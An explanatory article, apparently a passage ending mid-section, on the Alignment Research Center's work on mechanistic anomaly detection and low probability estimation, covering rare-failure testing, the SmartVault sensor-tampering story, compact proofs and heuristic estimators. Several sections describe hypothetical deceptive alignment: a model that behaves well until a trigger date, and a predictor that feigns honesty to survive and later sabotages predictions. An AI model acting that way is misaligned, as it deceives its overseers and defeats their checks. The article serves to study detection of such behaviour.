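# Mechanistic anomaly detection and low probability estimation: predicting rare and abnormal behaviour of neural networks from explanations of how they work

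## What problem are these methods meant to solve?

Mechanistic anomaly detection and low probability estimation are research problems in AI safety, the study of how to keep AI systems from causing serious harm. Both address failures that ordinary testing tends to miss. Low probability estimation means estimating how often a neural network produces a kind of output too rare to appear in any sample of practical size. Mechanistic anomaly detection means flagging inputs on which a network produces a normal-looking output through an unusual internal process. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit research group, gave both problems their present form and hopes to solve them using explanations of how networks work.

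### Why testing runs out

A neural network is a long calculation with a great many adjustable numbers, called weights. It takes in text or an image as a list of numbers. Each layer multiplies the list it receives by weights, adds up the products and applies a simple nonlinear function. The weights stay the same from one input to the next, while the intermediate results, called activations, change. During training, a program runs the network on a very large number of examples and adjusts the weights a little at a time to improve a score. Deployment, when people put the network to use, comes after training. Developers can look up any weight or activation, but the numbers are unlabelled, and developers can't predict from reading through billions of them what the network will do on an input nobody has tried.

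An input distribution assigns a probability to each possible input. Training improves a network's average score over one such distribution, and an input that turns up once in a billion draws hardly affects that average. A network can therefore fail disastrously on that input and still have an excellent average score.

Random testing can also miss rare failures. Suppose a tester draws N inputs at random and sees no failure. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of this is (1 − p)^N. The tester can rule out, with 95% confidence, any p that makes this chance less than 5%. Setting (1 − p)^N = 0.05 and taking logarithms gives N × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3. Since ln(1 − p) ≈ −p when p is small, p ≈ 3/N, so the tester can't rule out failure rates below about 3/N. Doctors have long used this rule. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) urged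 surgeons to remember it whenever they read of a complication rate of zero, and described it as good for N above 30.

A bound of 3/N is low enough for most purposes, but it may not be for a widely used AI system. After a million tests without a failure, the bound is still three failures per million uses. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, by Angell, Singhal and colleagues, notes that people now query language models billions of times a day. At one billion queries a day, the bound allows 3,000 failures a day. To bring it below one expected failure a day, the tester would need more than three billion tests without a failure.

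Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, observe that a test sample with no failures cannot distinguish a failure rate of 10⁻¹⁰ from one of 10⁻²⁰. A model used a trillion times would fail about a hundred times at the higher rate and almost certainly never at the lower one.

All of this assumes that the inputs in use come from the same distribution as the tests, which is often false. A distribution shift is a change in the inputs a model receives, for example between training and deployment, and it can make a rare failure common. Suppose a model fails only on an odd kind of input, and on half of those, and that this kind makes up one in ten million test inputs. A million random tests then have about a 95% chance of finding no failures. If the odd kind grows to one input in a hundred after release, the model fails once in every 200 uses. The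 shift can be accidental or deliberate. For example, users write "jailbreaks", prompts that get around a language model's safety training, and they can enter these on purpose however rare such prompts were in the test set.

The usual remedy is adversarial training. A "red team" searches for inputs that make the model misbehave, and the developers train the model on whatever the team finds. This helps with the failures the team finds, but users may try inputs it never considered or search harder than it did. Wu and Hilton also cite evidence that resistance to one search method generally carries over poorly to another.

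### The quantity to estimate

Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* (2024) sets the problem up with an imaginary engineering assistant. Call the assistant M. Given a project description x, it suggests an action M(x). A catastrophe detector C looks at the action and returns 1 if it is catastrophic and 0 if not. "Catastrophic" has a demanding meaning here: behaviour that must never happen in the real world, even once. A self-driving car that hits a pedestrian does great harm but falls short of it, while the destruction of all life on Earth qualifies. D is the input distribution. The quantity to estimate is

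E[C(M(x))], with x drawn from D.

E stands for the expected value, or average. Since C only returns 0 or 1, its average is the probability that M does something catastrophic on an input from D. Low probability estimation is the attempt to estimate this probability when it is too small to measure by sampling. For example, with a budget of a billion runs of the model, the interesting cases are those with a probability below one in a billion (Hilton, 2025, *Low probability estimation*).

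ARC assumes that C takes too many resources to run on every output but can still be used during training, so developers can't rely on it to check every output and block the bad ones. Blocking an output can also be dangerous if the model is in the middle of a high-stakes task and there is no safe fallback.

D can differ from the distribution the model was trained on. For example, a red team's procedure for producing test inputs also defines a distribution. That procedure might have, say, a one-in-a-trillion chance of producing a catastrophic input, and the team might never see one. An estimate of E[C(M(x))] on that distribution would reveal the danger their search had missed. But how informative the estimate is depends on the choice of D. A uniform distribution over all possible inputs includes every catastrophic input, but nearly all of its inputs are noise that no user would send.

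ARC concedes that it does not know how to build a good C. Its default idea is to use a weaker AI system that people trust, and to give it extra time to examine each action, question M about it and run its own experiments. This might work reasonably well even if the weaker system catches only a small share of the catastrophes. It fails if M can find catastrophic actions that C has no chance of recognising, because E[C(M(x))] is then tiny even though M is dangerous.

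### The diamond in the vault

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) illustrates this difficulty with a story that ARC has used ever since. A building called the SmartVault protects a diamond with machinery too complicated for its owner to operate, so an AI system operates it. The central part of the system is a predictor, which takes the camera's recording so far and a proposed sequence of actions, and predicts the video the camera would record next. People rate these predicted videos, another model learns to imitate the ratings, and a search procedure picks the actions whose predicted video gets the best rating.

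Two different plans can produce the same video. One keeps the diamond on its pedestal, while the other lets a thief take it and leaves a convincing picture of a diamond in front of the camera. The second plan is sensor tampering, which makes the measurements look good without making the measured thing good. Both plans get the highest score, so the search procedure will choose whichever one it happens to find.

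More cameras would help, and the three authors favour many independent sensors. They don't want to rely on these, partly because a sufficiently sophisticated plan might defeat any number of cameras, and partly because they dislike an arrangement in which the owner keeps adding sensors to protect the diamond from the vault's own AI.

The predictor has to predict the tampered video correctly, which it could hardly do unless its activations reflected the tampering, in the sense that they would differ if the camera were showing the real room. Eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) is the problem of getting a model to report what it knows in this sense. One approach is to train the model to answer questions in easy cases, where people are sure of the right answer, and hope that it still answers truthfully in hard ones. However, the "reporter" (the part of the model that answers) would score equally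 well on the easy cases whether it described the predictor's internal picture of the room or what a person watching the video would believe. These two kinds of reporter would give different answers only when the video would fool a person, which is when the owner most needs the truth.

*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, 2026) proved that no training strategy based on feedback and depending only on an agent's behaviour is certain to produce an honest agent, even if the feedback during training is perfect. The theorem doesn't show that such training usually fails, and it doesn't rule out strategies that also use the model's weights and activations.

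In 2022, the Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* proposed looking inside the predictor without using questions and answers. The owner collects a trusted set of cases in which the diamond appears on camera and really is in the vault, then looks for the normal reason why the predictor outputs a diamond in those cases. For a predictor that works like a physics simulation, the reason might be roughly that the cameras pick up light from a stable arrangement of atoms. When a new input also leads to a predicted diamond, the owner checks whether it does so for the normal reason.

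Suppose a robber swaps the diamond for a fake between two frames of video. The picture stays the same, but now because the robber copied the diamond's appearance, so the normal explanation no longer applies. ARC argues that this would be true even if the fake matched the diamond atom for atom. Normally the atoms stay in place because small disturbances cannot move them far, but here the robber carefully designed an enormous disturbance to leave everything as it was.

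In a 2023 interview with Daniel Filan, ARC researcher Mark Xu used a widget factory to explain how mechanistic anomaly detection differs from the ordinary kind. In ordinary anomaly detection, the factory measures each widget and throws out any that lie several standard deviations from the average, without needing to know exactly what is wrong with them. Mechanistic anomaly detection applies the same idea to the process by which a network reached its output. It may therefore flag an innocent-looking input that the network processes in an unusual way, and pass a strange-looking input that goes through the usual process. The method depends heavily on the trusted set, because if tampering had already occurred there unnoticed, the method would treat tampering as part of the normal reason.

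### Models that behave well for the wrong reason

The AI system in the vault story doesn't need any goal beyond producing a well-rated video. A worse possibility is deceptive alignment, in which a model behaves well in training because it expects this to serve other goals later. Hilton's example is a model that works out the current year every time it runs. It does what its developers want until 2032, then does something completely different.

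To catch this by testing, someone would have to convince the model that 2032 had arrived. Changing the dates on some newspaper articles may not be enough, since a capable model could notice that the rest of the news doesn't fit. ARC points out that a model could also misbehave at random, without needing a clue like the date. The probability could be small enough to escape notice in training but large enough for the misbehaviour to occur eventually over a longer deployment.

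Low probability estimation would make the tester's job easier. The tester could write a template for forged news, rather than one perfect forgery, and randomise whatever is hard to guess, such as the name of the president. The model might believe some version in that distribution, and nobody has to find that version as long as the estimate includes the small probability it contributes. The estimate can also be fairly crude. The catastrophic actions that the Alignment Research Center (ARC) has in mind are complicated, and a benign model would almost never take one by accident, so a deceptive model should stand out even if its rate of catastrophe is tiny in absolute terms. ARC acknowledges that the method could miss a deceptive model that misbehaves only on an input it can anticipate but the testers cannot produce, such as the solution to a cryptographic puzzle.

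Mechanistic anomaly detection doesn't require anyone to guess the trigger in advance. It examines each input as it arrives, and researchers hope that the first "2032" input would set off a process that played no part in the model's good behaviour during training. However, the warning comes only once such an input has arrived. Developers could then take the model offline and retrain it on that input, but the Alignment Research Center notes that even a temporary shutdown could be a catastrophe in some high-stakes situations.

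Both tasks therefore need an account of why the network behaves as it does. In the vault example, nobody can ask whether the diamond appears for the normal reason without stating what that reason is. For rare outputs, Hilton imagines a model in which three neurons (single units of the network, each producing one activation) detect three different details of the news, and the model behaves badly only if all three fire at once. If each fires on one input in 10,000, independently of the others, all three fire together on about one input in a trillion. A tester could calculate that rate without ever seeing it happen. ARC calls an account that supports this sort of reasoning a heuristic explanation.

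The Alignment Research Center (ARC) published its report on eliciting latent knowledge in December 2021 and set out mechanistic anomaly detection in 2022. A theoretical essay on low probability estimation followed in September 2024. That October, ARC's *Low Probability Estimation in Language Models* presented experiments by Wu and Hilton as ARC's first empirical paper. In 2025, ARC's *Competing with sampling* narrowed the programme to the more concrete goal of estimating a network's average output from its structure at least as well as random sampling can. ARC made some progress towards this goal that year, including on networks whose weights are drawn at random instead of trained, and Hilton presented early theoretical results in October.

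## What is a heuristic explanation, and why not use a proof?

A heuristic explanation is a formal account of why a computation has some property. It gives a best guess at a quantity, such as how often a network fails, which anyone can overturn by pointing out structure that the account missed. A proof is safer because no later discovery can overturn it. A case where researchers proved something about a trained network shows most clearly why ARC gives up that safety.

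### Proofs about a small network

In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) trained a very small transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, to output the largest of four whole numbers between 0 and 63. It had one layer and one attention head, a component that combines information from different positions in the input, weighting some more than others. They trained 151 copies from different random starting weights. On average, the copies gave the right answer on 99.92% of all possible inputs.

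A computer can prove that figure by brute force, running the network on all 64⁴ (about 17 million) possible inputs. This takes roughly 2⁴⁷ arithmetic operations. But each extra number in the input multiplies the work by at least 64, and a language model has far too many possible inputs to try them all.

A shorter proof has to use knowledge of how the network works. The team got this knowledge through mechanistic interpretability, which means working out a network's algorithm from its weights. They found that the attention head pays more attention to larger numbers, by a factor of about 3.4 for each step up, so 50 gets about 40 times as much attention as 47. The head then copies what it attends to into the output. Position in the list hardly matters, and neither does the direct path from the last number to the output that bypasses the head. The team also found that copying is unreliable for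 numbers below about 7, but this matters only if all four numbers are that small, which is true of roughly one input in 8,000.

Each proof consists of a program that calculates a number from the weights and a general argument that this number is never higher than the true accuracy of a network with those weights. The team wrote 102 such programs and measured each proof's length by how many operations its program performs.

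Their "cubic" proof checks simpler lists in place of every possible input. For (10, 25, 50, 31), these lists have the same largest number, the same last number and only one other value, such as (10, 10, 50, 31) and (25, 25, 50, 31). A mathematical property of this kind of transformer ensures that if the network gets all the simpler lists right, it gets the original right too. The number of cases then grows with the cube of the number of possible values (64), however long the input is. This proof is about four million times shorter than brute force, and it guarantees an accuracy of at least 95.3%.

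To go below cubic, the program has to avoid examining every combination of three numbers. It looks at two at a time and assumes the worst about the third. The guarantees then drop quickly, as these averages from Gross and colleagues show:

| Proof | Operations (approx.) | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Brute force | 2⁴⁷ | 99.92% |
| Cubic | 2²⁵ | 95.3% |
| Sub-cubic | 2²¹ | 70.2% |
| Sub-cubic, with attention and direct route simplified | 2²¹ | 61.0% |
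| Quadratic treatment of attention and direct route | 2²¹ | 28.3% |

The methods in the last two rows save almost no computation on a network of this size, partly because the team found no efficient way to bound the copying step and still had to multiply out its matrices in full. One variant, which left out the team's best techniques, guaranteed an accuracy of only 0.0003%, or about 57 of the 17 million inputs.

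The proofs are also useful for grading explanations. Some of the sub-cubic proofs treat the network's attention as following a single pattern (bigger numbers get more weight). Proofs of the same length gave tighter bounds for networks that followed this pattern more closely. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) therefore treats compact proofs as a test for any mechanistic explanation, however researchers arrived at it, since a good explanation should lead to a short proof with a tight bound.

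The results do little to rule out rare failures, though. The cubic proof allows a failure rate of up to 4.7%. About 64 random tests without a failure would support the same bound with 95% confidence, by the 3/N rule. The proof makes the bound certain, but 4.7% is still many orders of magnitude above the one-in-a-billion failure rates that low probability estimation is meant for.

### Why worst-case bounds get loose

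A proof must treat anything it doesn't describe exactly as an error term and allow for the error's worst possible value. Gross and colleagues compare this to setting every unexplained part of the network to the values that would do the most damage.

Suppose the margin by which the right answer wins is f(x, y) + g(y, z), where x, y and z are numbers in the input. A lower bound that takes little compute is the smallest value of f plus the smallest value of g. But f may be smallest when y is 3 and g when y is 60, and no input has both, so the proof counts the network as failing in a situation that can't arise. If g depends mostly on y and hardly at all on z, the proof can reduce this error by averaging g over z, adding the average to f before finding the minimum, and bounding only the small remainder separately. In the basic sub-cubic proof, this method raised the guarantee from 34.9% to 70.2%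 with about the same amount of compute. Applying it required knowing which parts of the network barely vary.

Other errors have no such remedy. The network's attention scores come from multiplying several matrices, and in the resulting table the main pattern is about 620 times as strong as the next one, so replacing the table with that pattern alone causes little error. Simplifying each matrix before multiplying would take less computation. However, if the proof assumes that the small errors from these simplifications combine in the worst possible way, its bound on the total error is orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, which is too loose to be useful.

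For example, 100 errors that are each +1 or −1 could add up to 100 in the worst case, but if their signs are unrelated, the total is usually around 10 in either direction. To use the smaller figure, a proof would have to show that the errors mostly cancel. Gross and colleagues speculate that for many networks there is no short, understandable reason why the errors don't build up. If so, better interpretability wouldn't make the proof work, because there would be no such reason to find.

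ARC's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* treats this as a general difficulty, because it is hard to prove that something has no structure. Most people would guess that a tenth of the decimal digits of π are zeros, because the digits look random, but nobody has proved it. The same is true of the output of some cryptographic hash functions (programs that scramble data) and the spread of a gas through a room. ARC values the work on compact proofs and helped fund it, but considers provable guarantees unworkable for large networks in the long run.

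Unlike a proof, a heuristic explanation assumes that there is no structure except what someone has pointed out, and gives a best guess on that basis. Interpretability researchers already do this informally. When they find that a curve-detecting neuron feeds into another neuron, they assume that no third neuron cancels its effect unless someone finds one.

ARC tried this on the same network that finds the largest of four numbers. Gabriel Wu, then visiting ARC, drafted an explanation that roughly follows the cubic proof but approximates the error terms instead of bounding them. ARC reports that the estimates came out "much closer" to the true accuracy than the proofs' lower bounds. This is encouraging, but the comparison is a little unfair, because a lower bound has to err on the low side while an estimate can miss in either direction, and the cubic bound was already within five percentage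 points of the true accuracy. One success on a network that can be checked exhaustively also does not show how far to trust such estimates when exhaustive checking is impossible.

### The presumption of independence

*Formalizing the presumption of independence* (Christiano, Neyman and Xu, 2022) sets out the rule behind such guesses. If you have estimates of the probabilities of A and B but know nothing about how the two are related, the rule is to estimate the probability of both as P(A) × P(B), and to revise this if you later notice a connection. Mathematicians use this rule all the time, and Terence Tao stated it in almost the same form in 2012.

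A standard example is twin primes, which are pairs of primes that differ by 2, such as 11 and 13. About one in ln N of the whole numbers x up to a large N is prime, and x + 2 is prime about as often. Nobody knows how to calculate exactly how often both are prime. If we presume that x being prime is independent of x + 2 being prime, both are prime for a fraction of about 1/(ln N)² of these numbers, so there should be about N/(ln N)² pairs of twin primes up to N. This estimate grows without limit as N grows, which suggests that there are infinitely many of them, as mathematicians widely believe but haven't proved.

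If x is odd, so is x + 2. Two unrelated numbers are both odd a quarter of the time, but x and x + 2 are both odd half the time, so accounting for this doubles the estimate. Divisibility by 3 lowers it. Two unrelated numbers are both non-multiples of 3 in 4/9 of cases, but x and x + 2 are in only 1/3, so the estimate must be multiplied by 3/4. The same calculation for 5 gives a factor of 15/16, and the factors get closer to 1 as the primes get larger. Together, the known corrections raise the original estimate by about 30%.

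These changes are modest, but a new argument can also completely overturn an estimate. The first calculation would work just as well for pairs x and x + 1, and would predict that infinitely many of them are both prime. But one of the two numbers is always even, so the only such pair is 2 and 3.

Cubes are a less obvious case. Fermat's last theorem implies that a³ + b³ = c³ has no solution in positive whole numbers. A heuristic argument based on how thinly cubes are spread gives probability 1 that a solution exists, with about three expected among numbers up to a million. A search that far finds none, which would happen by chance about 5% of the time even if the estimate were right. The search fails because solutions to this equation aren't independent of each other. A formula turns any solution into a larger one, and a careful analysis shows that every large solution would have to come from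 a smaller one through this formula. Since there are no small solutions, there are none at all, and the estimated probability falls from 1 to 0.

Christiano and colleagues say that their heuristic probabilities measure only the uncertainty due to chance and leave out the possibility that somebody has overlooked a connection. A heuristic probability therefore isn't a level of confidence. This matters for AI safety because a hidden trigger in a network is the sort of connection that somebody might overlook, so we can trust an estimated failure rate of one in a trillion only as far as we trust the search for structure it is based on.

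### Heuristic estimators

To make this kind of reasoning precise, the 2022 paper defines a heuristic estimator, which is a program that takes a formal description of a quantity Y and a set of arguments π₁, …, πₙ, and returns a best guess:

G(Y | π₁, …, πₙ).

G resembles a program that checks proofs, but a proof checker establishes nothing about a statement until it receives a valid proof, while G always returns a number, even with no arguments. G takes a set of arguments because a heuristic argument may need to be weighed against others, whereas one valid proof settles a question. G doesn't look for arguments itself, so a poor set will produce a poor estimate.

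*Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) gives a small example. Let Y be the sum of the sixth decimal digits of √101, √102, …, √120. With no arguments, G should treat each digit as equally likely to be anything from 0 to 9, which averages 4.5, and return 20 × 4.5 = 90. Given a proof that the sixth decimal digit of √101 is 5, G should return 5 + 19 × 4.5 = 90.5. A proof that the sixth decimal digit of √102 is 4 brings the estimate back to 90. Once G has received all twenty digits, it returns the exact answer, 78.

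Random sampling is also a heuristic estimator by this definition, but ARC wants something narrower. ARC admits that sampling is better in one respect. If a circuit outputs 1 on 1,000 random inputs, that is more convincing than a heuristic argument that it usually outputs 1, because an overlooked connection can't undo the evidence. But the samples don't show why the circuit outputs 1, since you could collect the same evidence from a circuit too scrambled for anyone to read. An argument from the circuit's structure can also sometimes quickly estimate a probability that is far too small to estimate by sampling.

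### Propagating means and covariances

A circuit with three inputs is enough to show how an estimate of this kind works in practice. Let x, y and z be random bits, each equal to 1 with probability 1/2, independently of the others. Define

u = x AND y, v = x AND z.

Each of u and v equals 1 with probability 1/4. If nobody has pointed out a relation between them, we estimate P(u AND v) as 1/4 × 1/4 = 1/16. This is too low because both depend on x. They are both 1 exactly when x, y and z are all 1, which has probability 1/8.

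The correction is the covariance of u and v, which is the average of their product minus the product of their averages. Covariance is positive if two quantities tend to be high together and zero if they are independent. Here, u and v are both 0 when x is 0, and when x is 1, each is 1 half the time, independently of the other. Each therefore averages x/2 for a given x, so their covariance is a quarter of the variance of x. That variance is 1/4, so the covariance is 1/4 × 1/4 = 1/16. Adding this to the first estimate gives 1/16 + 1/16 = 1/8, the true value.

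Mean and covariance propagation does this step by step through a whole computation. The estimator keeps a mean for every quantity and a covariance for every pair, and updates them at each gate. Since a AND b is just the product ab for bits, its mean is

E[ab] = E[a]E[b] + Cov(a, b).

The estimator also needs the covariance of the new quantity with each existing quantity c. In general this depends on how a, b and c vary together. If nobody has pointed out a three-way relation beyond what the pairs already imply, the presumption of independence gives

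Cov(ab, c) ≈ E[a]Cov(b, c) + E[b]Cov(a, c).

In the example, Cov(u, x) is 1/2 × 1/4 = 1/8, and Cov(u, v) is 1/2 × 1/8 = 1/16. The estimator can therefore compute the effect of the shared x without anyone deriving it separately.

Without covariances, small errors in the reasoning can have large effects. Christiano and colleagues illustrate this with a circuit in which two AND gates share an input. Treating all its gates as independent gives an output probability of 30/64, but the correct value is 1/4.

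Covariances aren't always enough either. Let w = x XOR y, which is 1 when exactly one of x and y is 1. Any two of x, y and w are independent, so all the covariances are zero and the estimated probability that all three are 1 is 1/8. But they can never all be 1, because w is 0 when x and y are both 1. To avoid this error, the estimator would have to track relations among three quantities, as an extension called cumulant propagation does. However, the general version that ARC tried in 2022 often returned probability estimates below 0 or above 1.

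The same bookkeeping applies to a neural network. If a layer's activations have mean μ and covariance matrix Σ, multiplying them by a weight matrix W gives exactly mean Wμ and covariance WΣWᵀ. The nonlinear function that follows is harder to handle, because its average output depends on the whole shape of the distribution. One option is to treat the values as following a bell curve, work out the new means and covariances, and go on to the next layer. This takes little computation and needs no samples. However, Christiano and colleagues say that bell curves fitted to each layer in turn are far too simple to explain everything a network might do.

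### What a good estimator should satisfy

A program could follow these rules and still give silly answers when it has to combine several arguments, so the 2022 paper lists six properties a reasonable estimator should have. Its estimate of a constant should be that constant, and its estimate of a sum should be the sum of its estimates of the terms. Given a proof that Y is at least 0, its estimate of Y should never fall below 0, whatever other arguments it receives. Adding irrelevant arguments shouldn't change the estimate, and neither should repeating or reordering the arguments. If no argument suggests that two quantities are related, its estimate of their product should be the product of its estimates of each. The authors knew of no estimator with all six properties.

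A heuristic estimator can easily give inconsistent estimates. One simple candidate takes proofs that a quantity Y lies between two limits and returns the midpoint. Let A and B be two bits about which nobody can prove anything useful. Exactly one of the products AB, A(1 − B), (1 − A)B and (1 − A)(1 − B) equals 1, so the four add up to 1. But all anyone can prove about each product is that it is 0 or 1, so the candidate estimates each one at 1/2, and its estimates add up to 2 instead of 1.

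Christiano and colleagues explain that a valid argument can also make an estimate worse. Suppose A, B and C are each +1 or −1, and G estimates their sum at 0. A proof that A is +1 moves the estimate to 1. If B and C are both −1, the true sum is −1, so the new estimate is further off than the old one. Someone who wanted to distort the estimate could therefore choose valid arguments that all push it in one direction.

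The 2024 paper looks for a further property. Its starting point is that an estimator shouldn't be able to predict its own errors. If the arguments G already has imply that the next one will raise its estimate, G should have returned the higher number to begin with. In probability theory this is the law of iterated expectations: your best guess at what you will believe after learning more is what you believe now. For an estimator, the matching condition is

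G(G(Y | Π) | Π′) = G(Y | Π′),

where Π′ is a smaller set of arguments contained in Π. In the example with square roots, take an estimator that has received only the digit of √101. Its estimate of what it would return after also receiving the digit of √102 should be 90.5, even though it would in fact return 90. A stronger condition, called error orthogonality, requires that G's errors also be uncorrelated, as far as G can tell, with its estimates of other quantities.

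Christiano and colleagues don't prove that any reasonable estimator obeys such a law, and they find two problems with the conditions. A program might satisfy the first condition trivially, by detecting when a question is about one of its own estimates and returning G(Y | Π′). The conditions also concern G's estimates of its own output, so they give little guidance about what G should return for simpler questions.

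They therefore try a version based on actual problems and their answers instead. An estimator f is accurate with respect to a predictor X if, over a chosen distribution of problems, the average of (Y − f(Y)) × X is zero, where Y is the true answer and f(Y) is the estimate. They prove that this holds exactly when adding a multiple of X to f can't reduce its average squared error. Ordinary linear regression has this property, so it can be used to merge estimates from different arguments, provided that someone can calculate how those estimates are correlated.

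Their main negative result is that this calculation can be intractable. The test problem is to find the average of a product of n random numbers that follow a joint bell-curve distribution. The exact answer is a sum with one term for every way of sorting the n numbers into pairs. Four numbers give three terms, while twenty give more than 650 million. A natural estimate adds up only some of the terms. Merging two such partial sums by regression requires knowing how many terms they share. The paper proves that counting the shared terms is "#P-hard", meaning at least as hard as counting all the solutions to a very general kind of logic puzzle. Nobody expects a fast method for that to exist. They conjecture, but haven't proved, that no fast method of any other kind could merge the estimates with perfect accuracy.

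Approximate merging is more promising. The paper gives an algorithm that estimates the overlap by sampling, and proves that it runs in a reasonable time unless the estimates being merged are near-duplicates, which can make it exponentially slow. The paper leaves open whether another algorithm could avoid this.

The paper's other test case, estimating the permanent of a square table of numbers, suggests that accuracy may be the wrong goal anyway. To compute the permanent, you choose one entry from each row and column, multiply them, and add up the results over all possible choices. For the table with rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), it is 1 × 4 + 2 × 3 = 10. The paper describes three quick estimates based on the row totals, the column totals and the grand total, which give 10.5, 12 and 12.5 for this table. Multiplying the first two and dividing by the third is a natural way to combine them and gives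 10.08, but it fails the accuracy test. The regression that passes the test can return a negative number for a table with no negative entries, such as a three-by-three table with a single 1 and eight 0s.

Christiano and colleagues conclude that accuracy isn't an adequate substitute for the original idea, partly because the choice of a distribution of problems is arbitrary. They still think that an estimator shouldn't be able to predict its own errors, but they haven't found a satisfactory way to formalize this. They also describe an algorithm from Eric Neyman's 2024 doctoral thesis that handles sums correctly and respects proofs for Boolean circuits, but whose estimates change when it receives uninformative arguments. The general-purpose estimator therefore remains hypothetical. Specific methods such as covariance propagation can be useful without it, but the theory doesn't yet provide a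 way to combine their results with other arguments.

### Counting surprise in bits

Even with a perfect estimator, people would need some way to tell good explanations from bad ones. Causal scrubbing, which Lawrence Chan and others at Redwood Research proposed in 2022, is a rival way to do this, from interpretability research. A researcher states which parts of a network matter for a behaviour and what information each carries. A program then replaces activations with ones from other inputs wherever the explanation implies that this should make no difference. If the network still performs well, the explanation passes. The method tests explanations by experiment rather than deducing the behaviour from the weights. It shows whether performance survives on the sampled inputs, so it has trouble with behaviour too rare to appear among them.

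ARC proposes to measure explanations by what it calls surprise accounting. The idea is to ask how surprising a fact remains once you have the explanation, and to add the cost of the explanation itself:

total surprise = surprise of the explanation + surprise given the explanation.

Both parts are measured in bits. An event with probability p carries log₂(1/p) bits of surprise, so a fair coin landing the way you called it carries one bit. The part for the explanation itself counts the things that could have been otherwise but happened to work out. The two parts correspond to a proof's length and the looseness of its bound, but because they share a unit, we can trade one off against the other.

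ARC's example is a circuit of AND, OR and NOT gates with eight inputs. Every input feeds into both a top half and a bottom half, each a tree of seven gates, and a final gate combines their outputs. The gates look random, but the circuit outputs TRUE on all 2⁸ = 256 inputs. Without an explanation, each output is like a coin toss, so the total surprise is 256 bits: 0 for the explanation plus 256 for the outputs.

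The final gate is an OR, which returns TRUE three quarters of the time on random inputs. Knowing this makes 256 TRUEs in a row less surprising. Specifying that the gate is an OR when it might have been an AND takes 1 bit. The remaining surprise is 256 × log₂(1/0.75), or about 106.25 bits, so the total is about 107.25 bits.

The next pattern is in the NOT gates of the two halves. Wherever an original input enters the top half through a NOT gate, it enters the bottom half without one, and vice versa. In later layers the NOT gates match. The values entering the two halves are therefore exact opposites. With no information about which gates are AND and which are OR, the estimated correlation between the halves weakens at each layer, from −1 to −0.5, then −0.25, and finally −0.125 at the last gate. The remaining negative correlation makes it a little less likely that both halves are FALSE, which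 raises the estimated chance of TRUE from 0.75 to 0.78125. The pattern covers 15 pairs of connections and takes 15 bits to describe, on top of the 1 bit for the OR gate. It reduces the surprise by barely more than 15 bits, to about 91.17, which brings the total to about 107.17.

The bottom half also has an OR gate wherever the top half has an AND gate, and the other way round. By De Morgan's laws, swapping AND with OR and negating the inputs negates the output. Together with the pattern, this means the bottom half always gives the opposite of the top half, so one of them must be TRUE, and so must the final OR. Specifying the gate swaps takes 7 more bits, one for each pair of gates, and leaves no surprise, so the total is 16 + 7 = 23 bits.

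Barring a fluke, no better explanation could lower the total surprise in this case, because ARC built the circuit by choosing the top half at random, copying it in negated form and joining the two with an OR. More generally, ARC suggests comparing the total surprise with the amount of optimisation that went into producing the fact. If the two match, there is no reason to expect a better explanation.

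Only the final explanation here is a proof, but the earlier ones still get a score. This is the advantage over compact proofs, where an incomplete explanation may give no useful bound. The scores depend on what counts as a choice that could have gone differently, which is obvious for a circuit of AND and OR gates but much less so for a network with billions of weights. ARC hopes to handle this by giving an explanation its own adjustable parameters and training them alongside the network to minimize the total surprise. The score would not stop hand-picked arguments from misleading an estimator, though it would favour short arguments that explain a lot over long ones that merely list results.

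Surprise accounting also applies to memorisation. If a network has simply memorised a set of facts, ARC considers a lookup table of those facts a good enough explanation of why it gets them right, as long as no other explanation has a lower total. Suppose the network correctly answers 1,000 unrelated yes-or-no questions whose answers are as random as coin tosses. Listing the answers takes 1,000 bits and leaves no surprise, and no pattern would do better. Now suppose the network correctly adds any two numbers below 100. A table would need 10,000 entries, while an account of how the weights add digits and carry could be far shorter. If the network does add this way, the lookup table is a poor explanation, even though every entry is correct.

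## How would an explanation be used to flag a single input?

Before a program can check whether a network produced an output for the normal reason, somebody has to make that question precise.

### The formal problem

In its 2022 proposal, the Alignment Research Center starts with a function f that combines a network with some property of its output. In the vault story, f(x) could measure how strongly the network predicts that the diamond will appear on camera. D is a training set on which f(x) varies around its average, E[f], for ordinary reasons. Given a new input x*, the task is to work out how much of the difference

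f(x*) − E[f]

comes from the reasons behind the variation on D, and how much comes from new ones.

Suppose a network f adds two internal scores, u and v. On D, u is +1 or −1 equally often and v is always 0, so the average output is 0 and all the variation comes from u. Now suppose a new input x* gives f(x*) = 1. If u = 1 and v = 0, u accounts for the whole difference from the average, as it does on D. If u = −1 and v = 2, the output is the same, but u alone would have produced −1, and the other 2 comes from v, which was always 0 on D. The input is anomalous in this second case, even though half the inputs in D also give an output of 1.

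The split is easy when a network adds its activations, but networks also combine them in other ways. Suppose the network multiplies two activations, u and v, which are both normally 1 but are 3 and 2 on the new input. The output rises from 1 to 6. Raising u first adds 2, and raising v afterwards adds 3. In the other order, v adds 1 and u adds 4. So u is responsible for either 2 or 4 of the increase, depending on an arbitrary choice of order. ARC therefore needs a way to divide up effects in nonlinear functions. In 2022 it was working on a special case, in which covariance propagation accurately predicts how much the network's output varies on the training set.

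ARC is looking for a reason for the network's behaviour that can be given from its weights and the input distribution, without mentioning training. Such an explanation should be possible because, once training is over, the weights alone determine what the network does with an input. Training is also a reason in one sense, since the network predicts a stable diamond because developers trained it to match real recordings, in which diamonds stay where they are.

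Looking at what makes a model's outputs vary could help with deceptive alignment. ARC's example is a video predictor whose real goal is to maximize the number of paperclips. On D it predicts honestly because it has concluded that it must to survive. Its outputs vary across inputs because its beliefs about the scenes vary, while its decision to be honest stays fixed. Later it deliberately makes wrong predictions to help a robot rebellion, and its outputs then vary with its strategy. ARC hopes a detector could tell these cases apart, even though they involve the same parts of the model.

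### Strange inputs and strange processing

An ordinary outlier detector measures how far x* lies from the examples in D. It can therefore flag a strange input that the network processes in the usual way, or miss an ordinary-looking input that the network processes abnormally.

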